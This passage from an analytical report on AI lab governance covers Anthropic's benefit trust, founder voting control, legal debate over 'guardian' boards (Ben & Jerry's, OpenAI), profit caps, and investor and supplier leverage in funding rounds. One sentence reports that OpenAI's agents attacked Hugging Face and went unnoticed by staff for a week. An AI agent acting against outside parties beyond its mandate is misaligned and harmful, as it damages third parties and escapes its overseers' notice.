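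Frazier noted that the prospectus does not make clear who decides on a risky release. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the filing explicitly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace four of its directors.

This makes the trust a slower safeguard than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release directly. Trustees who objected to a launch would have to persuade the directors or executives to stop it, or replace directors and hope that the new ones acted in time. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Both apparently owe their seats to the trust, so the committee may be the trustees' most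 practical way to influence a release.

### The trust in use

The trust gained its power over the board gradually, as Anthropic reached milestones based on time and funding. Anthropic had allowed up to four years for the trust to elect a majority of the board. The trust's first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, joined in 2024, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed in 2025. The appointment of Narasimhan on 14 April 2026 appears to have given the trust its fourth director and its first majority.

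That majority lasted less than six weeks. Kreps stepped down on 22 May, and loops reported on 7 October that the trust had still not replaced him. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break ties, so his side would have won any vote that split the two groups. The trust could have restored its majority at any point by filling the seat. There is no sign that it missed a particular decision as a result, but it lacked its most important power for more than four months while Anthropic was rewriting its charter and preparing to list.

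The trust also has a right to advance notice. loops found that Anthropic must notify it before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares to someone else. This gives the trustees time to act through their directors. According to press reports, the trustees also learn of launches in advance and had a part in the decision to limit the release of Mythos, a 2026 Anthropic model that only selected organisations could use at first. That would be the best evidence so far of the trust affecting a safety decision, though it's unclear whether the trustees persuaded Anthropic's executives to limit the release or endorsed a limit the executives already wanted.

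Anthropic now gives the trustees a regular opportunity to comment publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company against five goals, the first of which is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". It ends with a commentary of about two pages by the trust, and Anthropic plans to repeat the report every year. The trustees could use future reports to disclose a disagreement, which might worry customers, staff and regulators even if it did not bind the company. However, Anthropic sets the goals and writes the assessment itself. Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) warn that the company has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society.

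### Protection from investors and control by founders

Anthropic's structure limits investor pressure, as its founders say it should. Shareholders who dislike an expensive delay can't replace the directors, and a bidder can't take over the company by buying its shares on the market. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave ABC News the example of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much more than Twitter's advisers thought the company was worth that Gadinis thinks its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they believed Musk was the wrong owner. A public benefit corporation could weigh such concerns, and a buyer of Anthropic would also need the cooperation of the trust and the founders.

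Investors don't seem to mind founder control much. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with unequal votes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with equal votes have trailed by 2.4 points. These figures don't show that founder control causes better returns, since founders of the most sought-after companies can more easily insist on keeping it. The figures also don't measure safety, but they help explain why Anthropic could sell its shares while offering buyers so little control.

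The main objection is that an arrangement meant to protect Anthropic from investors now gives control to seven people. Anthropic's 2023 account of the trust presented independent trustees as the check on shareholders. The founders gained their voting majority just before the listing, and the filing justifies it by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Two of the seven are the chief executive and the chair of the board. If the founders misjudged a risk, outside shareholders could not correct them. The trust could, but only through its directors, and the founders would have some influence over whether the trust's decision went to an employee vote.

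How serious this is depends on whether one expects the founders or the shareholders to be more careful. Dario Amodei has publicly called for slower AI development, and many shareholders would probably resist a slowdown. For now, founder control may well make Anthropic more cautious than shareholder control would. But the founders' voting share could last for decades, and it does not oblige them to keep those views. Each founder also has a lot of money at stake until they give their stock away.

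The complaint that the trust's rules are secret is partly out of date. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, described a trust that could block major decisions under undisclosed terms. Anthropic filed the trust agreement four days later. loops had also asked Anthropic to publish a voting agreement that the trust had signed, because such a contract could require the trust to appoint particular directors. Such agreements usually end when a company lists. Publishing the rules is an improvement, but it does not reveal what the trustees discuss, what executives tell them or why they left a board seat empty for months.

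The warnings in the prospectus are useful mainly as a legal defence. Shareholders who later sue over a costly delay will have trouble arguing that Anthropic misled them, because it told them in advance that it might put other interests first. The warnings make caution safer for the directors but don't require it. Anthropic could release every model as soon as it was ready without contradicting them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test will come when pursuing the public benefit "becomes costly". She expects competition, including from Chinese models with fewer restrictions, to tempt American labs to loosen their own.

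Others worry that independent overseers may have too much freedom. The law professor Jesse Fried has criticised a similar arrangement between the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and its parent company. He told Fortune (2026) that Ben & Jerry's independent directors could do great damage to the business and "couldn't easily be removed". Anthropic's removal clause partly addresses this concern, but only if the founders are willing to use it.

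## Legal analysis: do mission-protecting structures hold against investors?

Fried fears that independent overseers will have too much freedom. Legal scholars more commonly fear that these overseers will give in to founders, investors and staff who want profit. Others argue that who supplies a lab's money, computing and talent matters more than who appoints its board.

### Guardians who do too little

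*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will probably drift towards maximising profit despite their limits on shareholders. Hart and Zingales used "amoral drift" to describe what happens when a bidder who cares only about profit buys a responsible company. The note argues that the drift can happen without a takeover. The review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law*, which contains the note, says the pressure comes from "superstakeholders", who have large stakes in a start-up's future profits.

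*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) summarises the note's argument that employees paid in shares are the most important of these. Even if a charter takes away shareholders' votes, it can't stop employees from quitting. Much of a typical employee's wealth may also depend on one company, so a costly delay hurts them more than it hurts a diversified fund.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita reached a similar conclusion soon after the OpenAI crisis. He wrote that because labs need so much cash, even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive". He also asked whether directors whom investors cannot fire are any more likely to choose what is best for society. Independence removes one source of pressure but gives directors no reason to do the job well. Tallarita doubts that state attorneys general can make up for this, since they have too few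 staff and too much else to do.

There is some evidence of drift at Anthropic. Fried and Reiter cite a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026 that the company would no longer pause work on a model it could classify as dangerous if a competitor had released a comparable or better one. The change weakened a safety commitment while the trust was in place. However, the reported reason was competition, and nothing in the Journal's report suggests that employees wanted the change because of their shares.

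Employees have also quit because they wanted more caution. Anthropic began when a group left OpenAI over what Daniela Amodei called "concerns around the direction". The note is right that staff have power no charter can remove, but it is less clear that they will always use it to pursue profit. Its conclusion that drift may be "inevitable" is also hard to test, because when a lab delays a model, as OpenAI did in September 2026, one can always say that the lab has not drifted yet.

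### The Ben & Jerry's case

Fried and Reiter use "guardians" to mean overseers who choose their own successors and can override investors. They accept that guardians may do too little but argue, using an ice cream company as their main example, that they may also do too much.

Ben & Jerry's was known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had fallen nearly 50% from their peak. Unilever bought it in 2000 and, to close the deal, agreed to give the company a board with lasting power over its social mission. Unilever filled two of the board's eleven seats. Independent directors held the other nine and elected their own successors.

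Unilever appointed the chief executive, who ran the company's operations and finances. The board was responsible for the social mission and could block any use of the trademark, including a licence, that a majority reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand's integrity. The governing documents listed eleven social priorities, such as sustainability and opposition to a growth hormone given to cows, and described the mission as "nonpartisan".

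For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Waterbury, Vermont. If that is true, the arrangement worked as its designers intended at least once.

The public dispute was about Ben & Jerry's sales in territories beyond Israel's 1967 borders. Avi Zinger, who had held the licence to make and sell the ice cream in Israel since the late 1980s, also sold it in those territories. Ben & Jerry's directors, chaired from 2018 by the activist Anuradha Mittal, wanted those sales to end. Zinger could not easily comply, because Israeli law forbids a company to refuse customers based on location.

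On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, and that the brand would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had inserted the sentence about staying in Israel against the directors' wishes, and they told NBC that it did not reflect their position.

At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever shares. Zinger, whose licence was about to expire, sued. In June 2022 Unilever settled by giving him the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely, using the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

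The directors sued Unilever the following month. In a settlement that December, Unilever promised $5 million to human rights groups that Mittal would choose, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent. It also agreed to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. A later amendment set the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years. In 2024 the directors sued again, alleging that Unilever had blocked the donations and had not paid the farmers, which Unilever denied.

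Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in 2025 as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit that disqualified Mittal and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge both changes.

### How much the guardians were to blame

Fried and Reiter call this outcome "double trouble" because the directors harmed investors and also achieved the opposite of their own goal. Fried discloses having testified as an expert in a private arbitration related to one of these disputes.

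The harm to investors is difficult to measure. Fried and Reiter write that Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value in a very short period, but also that it released disappointing results at around the same time. The news report they cite for the fall has a headline about rising commodity prices. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the loss at $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months, a longer period in which even more causes could have contributed. Unilever's chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, but the Reuters headline that Fried and Reiter cite links it to a "debacle" involving the drug company GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

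The mission's failure is clearer, since Zinger ended up with stronger rights than before. But the directors won promises worth at least $25 million for causes they supported. Fried and Reiter count this as money the directors extracted by holding up the company, but from the directors' point of view it was a partial success.

One could also conclude that these directors had too little power. They could refuse to renew a licence but could not stop Unilever from transferring the business to the licensee. Magnum later removed them by rewriting the bylaws, so their positions were less secure than they had seemed. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of this move is disputed, and that for over four years everyone had acted as if the owner could not remove the directors. Both points suggest that the directors had enough power to challenge their owner but not enough to win.

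Fried and Reiter count OpenAI's firing of Altman as the second case of double trouble. They argue that the directors nearly wiped out the investors, and that Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati, whom they describe as among the most safety-minded researchers, left to start competitors. But OpenAI's valuation nearly doubled within a year, so investors who kept their stakes did very well. Murati's departure is also weak evidence of harm to safety, since she testified that her complaints about Altman were about management.

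### What a removal clause does to guardians

Fried and Reiter recommend that companies with guardians adopt a supermajority removal clause like Anthropic's. Trustees who know that shareholders could dismiss them are likely to avoid decisions that a large majority would strongly oppose. Fried and Reiter don't expect shareholders to use the clause when humanity is really at risk. They argue that many shareholders would agree with the trustees and that others would fear public criticism or government intervention. They therefore expect the clause to deter mainly unreasonable decisions.

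They acknowledge that it also makes the guardians more likely to do too little. This problem is probably worst when a danger is real but hard to prove. Shareholders can see what a delay costs, but they know much less than the lab about what it prevents, so a reasonable precaution may look unreasonable to them.

John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, lawyers who advised on the trust, defended the clause as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. They wanted the required majority to rise because the need for commitment would grow as Anthropic's technology became more powerful. They thought the trustees should be easiest to remove while the trust is new and the models are weaker. This reasonably answers Fried and Reiter's concern if any serious flaw in the trust appears early, but at Ben & Jerry's a serious flaw took 21 years to appear.

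In May 2026, before Anthropic published its prospectus, Fried and Reiter wrote that the founders might be able to block removal, but expected new share sales to dilute them. Instead, the founders received 50.1% of the general votes, and outside investors probably can't use the clause without them. The trustees therefore have less to fear from investors, and more from the founders, than Fried and Reiter supposed. Fried told Gioino that Anthropic's structure was untested, and that others might copy it if it worked for 10 or 15 years.

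OpenAI's investors have a similar but weaker power. Holders of two-thirds of the votes not held by the foundation can remove up to a third of the company's directors in any twelve-month period. The foundation then chooses the replacements, so Fried and Reiter think this power will rarely matter. They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will provoke another crisis, but they expect the risk to grow as successors take over.

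### Why Hershey and Novo Nordisk are poor comparisons

Charities and foundations have controlled some large companies for decades without scaring off investors. A trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the chocolate maker, and a foundation appoints most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. OpenAI's foundation might prove as stable.

Fried and Reiter explain why the examples of Hershey and Novo Nordisk don't apply to OpenAI. At both companies, the controlling body and the other shareholders want nearly the same thing. The Hershey trustees must keep money flowing to the school, and they would breach that duty by appointing directors who sacrificed profits for some other cause. The Novo Nordisk Foundation exists partly to give the company a stable basis, and its other aims, such as funding medical research, require large dividends. OpenAI's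 foundation, however, exists to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which may mean giving up a profitable product.

The contrast is slightly less sharp than this suggests, because OpenAI's foundation owns 26% of the company and can give away more if the company earns more. Fried and Reiter accept that this may make the foundation's directors less willing to sacrifice profit. This resemblance to Hershey's trust is reassuring only for investors.

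Other companies with a social mission, such as the clothing maker Patagonia and the software company Mozilla, have no outside investors for their guardians to override. Fried and Reiter could find only three that do: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Informal leverage

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, argues that governments should not encourage other AI companies to copy the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, largely because a board with full legal control may still depend on people who want profit. Venture funds usually pay in stages, so a start-up that displeases them may run out of money. Cloud companies can withhold computing power, and a famous founder can threaten to leave.

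Weiss shows that such pressure can work even on a guardian who cares only about the public. Suppose a product would bring society a net benefit of V, and a safety feature would add 10 to that benefit. An investor threatens to shut the company down unless it releases the product immediately, without the feature. A shutdown would bring society a net benefit of 0.

| V, without the feature | Guardian's choice if left alone | Guardian's choice under threat | Loss to society |
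| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −15 | No release (0) | No release (0) | 0 |
| −5 | Release with the feature (+5) | Let the company close (0) | 5 |
| +5 | Release with the feature (+15) | Release without the feature (+5) | 10 |

In the last row, the guardian gives in with good reason, because a useful product with some avoidable risk is better than no product. Only a guardian who refused every avoidable risk would resist, and Weiss thinks such a guardian would serve the public badly.

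The example assumes that the investor would be willing to carry out the threat, even though closing the company would destroy the investor's own stake, and that nobody else would provide the money. Both assumptions are more plausible for a small start-up than for a lab with $131 billion in the bank.

Weiss also doubts that guardians free from pressure would always make better decisions. Founders usually understand a new technology better than outside directors do. Guardians who distrust the founders' motives may block a safe product even when the founders honestly say it is safe. Weiss therefore thinks profit-seeking founders might be the better judges where the main danger is technical, as with an AI system that controls missiles. Guardians may do better where the harm is social and easy for a technical expert to miss, as with a music recommender that narrows people's tastes.

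Boards full of diplomats and executives may miss technical dangers, but insiders miss them too. OpenAI's own staff took a week to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Guardians can also have technical expertise, as Kolter and Christiano do.

### Profit caps

OpenAI's caps on returns were supposed to make investors and staff less eager to put profit ahead of safety. Weiss argues that this works only if investors mainly want the return on their shares. Deals that involved corporate investors supplied 89.7% of the capital for generative AI start-ups in 2023, and such investors often want something else, such as early access to the technology or a customer for their cloud services. Microsoft, for example, expected to earn more from cloud sales to OpenAI than from its capped return. Weiss also cites a survey of 79 corporate venture funds in which only 11% put financial goals above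 strategic ones.

Weiss also argues that a cap can make investors less willing to pay for caution. In his example, two shareholders each own half of a company with an expected sale value of $100 million. A proposed safety feature has a 50% chance of raising that value to $120 million by preventing lawsuits and a 50% chance of lowering it to $90 million because of its cost. On average it adds $5 million, so a shareholder without a cap expects to gain $2.5 million.

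Suppose one shareholder can receive at most $50 million. If the feature succeeds, that shareholder's half is worth $60 million, but the cap takes away the extra $10 million. If it fails, the shareholder receives only $45 million. The feature therefore lowers the shareholder's average payout from $50 million to $47.5 million, which gives the shareholder a financial reason to oppose it even though it benefits both the company and the public.

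This result depends on the kind of caution involved. Weiss's feature is a gamble, but many precautions work more like insurance. Suppose instead that the company is equally likely to sell for $160 million or $40 million, and that a precaution would guarantee a price of $96 million. The precaution would lower the expected price by $4 million but rule out a $40 million sale.

| Most the shareholder can receive | Expected change from Weiss's feature | Expected change from the insurance-like precaution |
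| --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | +$2.5m | −$2m |
| $50m | −$2.5m | +$13m |
| $5m | 0 | 0 |

The shareholder with the $50 million cap strongly favours this precaution, and the one without a cap opposes it. Capped investors resemble lenders, who gain little from a great success but still lose from a failure. They should therefore dislike safety research with uncertain benefits but like measures that prevent a ruinous accident. Those preventive measures seem more important for frontier labs, so Weiss's argument is a weaker objection to caps than it first appears.

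The effect also depends on the size of the cap. With a very low cap, the shareholder has no financial reason to oppose either measure, and even a little concern for others would be enough to win their support. A cap far above any likely return doesn't change the shareholder's incentives. This may have been true for years of OpenAI's first investors, whose returns were capped at 100 times their investment.

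### The choice of legal form

Weiss thinks becoming a public benefit corporation adds little protection, because the business judgment rule already protects directors of an ordinary Delaware company who can present safety spending as good for the business. A start-up can ask new investors to promise not to sue over safety decisions, but Delaware courts enforce such promises only if they are narrow and reasonable, and never for deliberate breaches of duty. The start-up can also give a safety-minded shareholder a contractual veto. Venture investors rarely sue founders, because other founders would then avoid taking their money.

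That last protection largely disappears when a company lists its shares, as Anthropic has, because most public shareholders don't need a founder's goodwill. Directors of an ordinary company also have to claim that caution will eventually be profitable. Anthropic similarly defended its structure by arguing that the usual ways of holding directors to account all push them towards shareholders' financial interests.

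Fried and Reiter agree with Weiss that a public benefit corporation's directors have almost complete discretion. The directors could give profit a weight of 20% and still win in court. Weiss concludes that this corporate form does little for the public, whereas Fried and Reiter warn that it does little for investors.

Law has nevertheless decided some important questions at OpenAI. Gadinis (2026), in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law*, observes that Musk and Altman fought over how to build AI by invoking charitable purpose, fiduciary duty and corporate control rather than going to Congress. Musk lost, but the attorneys general used their power over charities to keep the nonprofit in control, and SoftBank invested anyway. OpenAI badly needed the money, yet its investors did not get everything in the original plan, which is the best evidence against Weiss's view.

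Weiss adds that unusual structures can make it harder to raise money and hire, because investors may pay less for shares with weaker rights and talented staff may prefer employers that don't cap their gains. He thinks famous labs can manage this but a typical start-up cannot. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at only one or two labs would have a limited effect, because rivals would take up whatever profitable work the guardians refused.

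### How much three companies can show

Only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have had guardians whom investors could not remove, and both had a public crisis. Fried and Reiter treat this as a serious warning, but two cases are weak evidence of how often such structures fail. If the failure rate were only a quarter, two failures out of two would still happen by chance one time in sixteen. Fried and Reiter also don't compare these companies with similar companies with ordinary boards, some of which also have expensive fights with their chief executives.

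Anthropic's history is even less informative. Fried and Reiter suggest several reasons why it has avoided a crisis, including its youth, its leaders and the trust's limited powers, but admit they don't know which is right. They are still confident that the removal clause makes a crisis much less likely, a claim supported by their reasoning about incentives but not by Anthropic's short record. Weiss considers OpenAI and Anthropic too small a sample to generalise from and relies on theory instead.

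With so few cases, much depends on how one interprets the November 2023 crisis. Fried and Reiter blame directors who answered to nobody, and doubt that a board appointed by investors would have caused one. Weiss uses the episode to illustrate how money, computing and staff can defeat a board with full legal control. The note's argument about superstakeholders points to the employees, whose shares were at risk. The testimony fits Weiss best, since Microsoft's job offer swayed the directors when lobbying had not. But the offer also covered the employees' shares, which supports the note's argument.

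## Bargaining power in oversubscribed funding rounds

Weiss's example of an investor who threatens to close a company applies only if nobody else will provide the money. A funding round is oversubscribed when investors offer more than the lab will take, as they did with Anthropic for much of 2026. The lab can then turn down an investor who asks for a board seat or a faster launch and sell the shares to someone else. It can't as easily replace the companies that supply its chips and cloud services, and many of those companies are now shareholders too.

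### The size of the rounds

| Date | Lab | Amount raised | Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6bn | $157bn |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Up to $40bn | $300bn |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30bn | $380bn |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122bn | $852bn |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65bn | $965bn |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (listing and private sale) | $119.5bn | About $1.5tn |

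Anthropic planned to raise $10 billion in February 2026 but tripled the amount because of demand, according to Ontargetish's *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation, $14B revenue run rate* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that intense demand for the May round caused concern about "financial shenanigans" by people hoping to profit from the excitement. Even an investor who bought the entire May round would have owned less than 7% of the company.

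Anthropic also raised both the number of shares and the price in its stock market listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Names Seven Buyers for Conditional $26 Billion Placement* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company was offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78, for a total of at most about $64 billion. It sold 980 million at $83, and its underwriters took up an option on another 147 million. But there was a limit to what investors would pay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) notes that some had expected a valuation of $2 trillion.

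A lab can lose this bargaining power quickly. Your AI Reference (2026) puts OpenAI's March round at $122 billion, but by December the company was struggling to raise $20 billion.

### Choosing among investors

In October 2024, OpenAI asked investors in its $6.6 billion round not to fund five other companies. Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024) names Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence, the lab Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) identifies the other two as the search companies Perplexity and Glean, and says the request was not legally binding. The reports rely on unnamed sources. Clark's *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?* cites two people with direct knowledge of the request but lists only four companies.

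Venture funds once routinely avoided backing direct rivals, Clark notes, but this had changed by 2024. Investors quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Asks Investors Not To Back Rival Startups* (2024) said start-ups rarely insisted on exclusivity, and the firms Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz had already backed both OpenAI and xAI.

The request did not keep OpenAI's investors away from Anthropic for long. S&P Global (2024) lists Microsoft, Nvidia and the investment firm Altimeter among the participants in OpenAI's round. Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in November 2026. When Anthropic (2026) announced its May round, it quoted Altimeter's founder praising the lab's prospects. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion in Anthropic two months after investing $50 billion in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*.

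Investors with shares in several labs may be good for safety, because the race model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that they have less reason to want any one lab to cut corners. If investors had agreed to OpenAI's request not to fund its rivals, they would have had a stronger reason to want OpenAI to win.

OpenAI had the power to make demands of investors in 2024, but some investors still won the right to take back their money if the company did not restructure.

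A lab has less control over who invests through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that pools money from several people to buy a single stake. For *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, Mathews (2026) interviewed six people who had invested in Anthropic, some of them through such vehicles. A lab that wants to choose its shareholders has a reason to limit these vehicles, because it may not know whose money is in them. People who invest through them also have little chance of influencing the lab, since they usually deal only with the vehicle's manager.

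Famous founders can attract large sums before they have a product. The Decoder reported that Safe Superintelligence had raised about $1 billion by October 2024 on the promise of developing superintelligence as directly as possible.

### Large stakes without votes

Amazon and Google became two of Anthropic's largest shareholders without getting general voting rights. By the time Anthropic listed, 43% of its capital carried no vote, according to *L'IPO d'Anthropic* (Souissi, 2026).

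Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated in 2024 whether Google had "material influence" over Anthropic, the lowest level of control that would let the regulator review the partnership as a merger. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) found that Google had no board seat but could consult and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. In internal documents from both companies, the CMA found a lot of contact, mostly technical, but no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google. It concluded that Google did not have material influence, partly because Anthropic had spread its computing, distribution and funding across several companies.

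This is better evidence than most press reports, because the CMA could require the companies to hand over documents. But it was studying commercial policy, not safety decisions. The CMA also recognises in its guidance that a company may avoid a strategy because it expects a conflict with an investor, which might leave no written record. And the decision came before Anthropic signed most of its largest computing contracts.

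*Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by US Federal Trade Commission staff, covers the investments by Amazon and Google in Anthropic and by Microsoft in OpenAI. It found that some investors had rights beyond their shares. In at least one of the three partnerships, the cloud company received advance notice of important decisions. The labs also had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's cloud services. The staff noted that the cloud companies varied in how much they had used their rights.

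Anthropic's contracts limit Amazon to 12% of the company and Google to 14.99%, but each investor can waive its own limit (Zinner, 2026, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). Amazon held 14.6% after the listing, so either it waived the limit or the contract measures ownership differently. A limit that the investor can waive does little to protect the lab and may be more useful to the investor, for example in dealing with competition regulators.

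### The Pentagon dispute

Early in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department responded by moving to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that government contractors would then have to stop using Anthropic's technology entirely. This threatened a much larger part of the company's business than the department's own contract, worth about $200 million, or roughly 1% of annual revenue.

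Investors tried to calm Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which relied on unnamed sources. Amodei discussed the dispute with Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and the venture firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives. Some investors complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem". Others thought he could not give in without alienating employees and customers.

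The investors who spoke to Mathews were also divided. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with Anthropic's position, while Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost the company money. Amazon gave Anthropic little public help. Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic's best-known backers had stayed silent.

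Anthropic was still refusing to drop its restrictions when Reuters reported the lobbying in March. In August, a federal court ruled that the supply-chain label was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Between March and August, Anthropic raised $65 billion at about two and a half times its February valuation, so the dispute had not driven investors away.

Anthropic was unusually well placed to resist the investors' lobbying because it had closed its $30 billion round only three weeks earlier. The investors also asked for less than they might have. Reuters reports that they tried to prevent a ban, but does not report that any of them demanded an end to the restrictions.

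### The leverage of suppliers

Seven technology companies bought shares alongside Anthropic's listing: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners (Anthropic, 2026). They paid about $26.0 billion, at the same $83 price as the public, for shares without a general vote. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), five of the seven already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

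These purchases removed some of the suppliers' leverage. Google had promised up to $20 billion that Anthropic could request later if it met conditions that included revenue targets. Google spent about $10 billion on shares in November, which halved the conditional amount. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips, and it paid $2.5 billion of that at the listing. Anthropic therefore received about $12.5 billion without meeting the remaining conditions.

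Other funding still depends on what Anthropic does. The Next Web reported that Amazon paid $5 billion in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. The October prospectus described up to $15 billion, available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic meets milestones for computing capacity. Delaying a model would not necessarily make Anthropic miss a capacity milestone. A long delay is more likely to affect Google's funding, which depends on targets for revenue over the previous twelve months, although Anthropic says it has historically exceeded them.

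Broadcom leases equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to lend it up to $42 billion to pay the rent. Rijo found that the loans carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic takes them out during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". On $10 billion of new borrowing, the higher rate would add $400 million a year in interest.

The table compares an ordinary investor with Anthropic's suppliers. It includes SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic but is not known to own any of its shares.

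| Backer | What it could withhold or charge | When Anthropic would feel it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Venture fund | Money in the next round | At the next round, if nobody replaced it |
| Google | Up to $10bn, if Anthropic missed revenue targets | When Anthropic next asked for the money |
| Amazon | Up to $15bn, if Anthropic missed capacity milestones | When the next $5bn was due |
| Broadcom | A higher interest rate | On new loans, though interest is added to the debt instead of paid in cash |
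| SpaceX | Capacity costing about $3.1bn a month | 90 days after notice, so from about April 2027 |

With about $117 billion from the listing and private sale, Anthropic could probably manage for some time without the conditional money from Google and Amazon. Computing capacity would be much harder to replace, because new data centres take a long time to build and Anthropic's software may need changes to run on another company's chips. The FTC's staff warned that contracts and technical barriers of this kind make it harder for labs to change suppliers.

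Suppliers would also lose from a dispute. Anthropic is the largest user of Amazon's own AI chips, according to Albergotti. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion in total. A supplier with guaranteed payments has less reason to object if Anthropic delays a model, although it still needs Anthropic to earn enough to pay. The same guarantee also makes a delay more expensive for Anthropic. Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights do not show that any of them has pressured Anthropic.

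### Has an investor won a safety term?

A lab with a choice of investors can resist pressure to launch early, but it can also ignore investors who want more testing. Bargaining power therefore helps safety only if the people running the lab are more careful than the investors they turn away.

No investor is publicly known to have won a safety term, such as a minimum testing period or a right to delay a launch, in one of these rounds. Such a term could exist in private, since Anthropic redacted parts of its contracts and the CMA omitted some of Google's rights from its published decision. But a lab that markets itself as careful would have good reason to announce one, so the lack of an announcement is some evidence that investors have not obtained one. Google has a right to advise Anthropic's management and could use it to argue for caution, but Anthropic would not have to agree.

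An investor would have the best chance of getting a safety term when a lab was short of money, but that is also when delaying a model would hurt the lab most.

The closest known example comes from a supplier. After SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Anthropic in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that his company could take back the capacity if Anthropic's AI did things that "harm humanity". Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the press release did not mention this right and that it was unclear whether the contract did. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called the condition a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic. SpaceX may not need such a clause, because from early 2027 it can end the agreements on 90 days' notice without showing that Anthropic's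 models have harmed anyone.

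## Share prices: Google's launches after ChatGPT and market reactions since

Shareholders in a listed company, unlike investors in a private lab, can trade at any time, so the share price may move within minutes of a launch, an accident or a delay. These movements are easy to measure but hard to interpret, because several pieces of news may arrive on the same day and executives may have made their decisions before the price moved. Both problems affect the best-known example, Google's response to ChatGPT.

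### Google's response to ChatGPT

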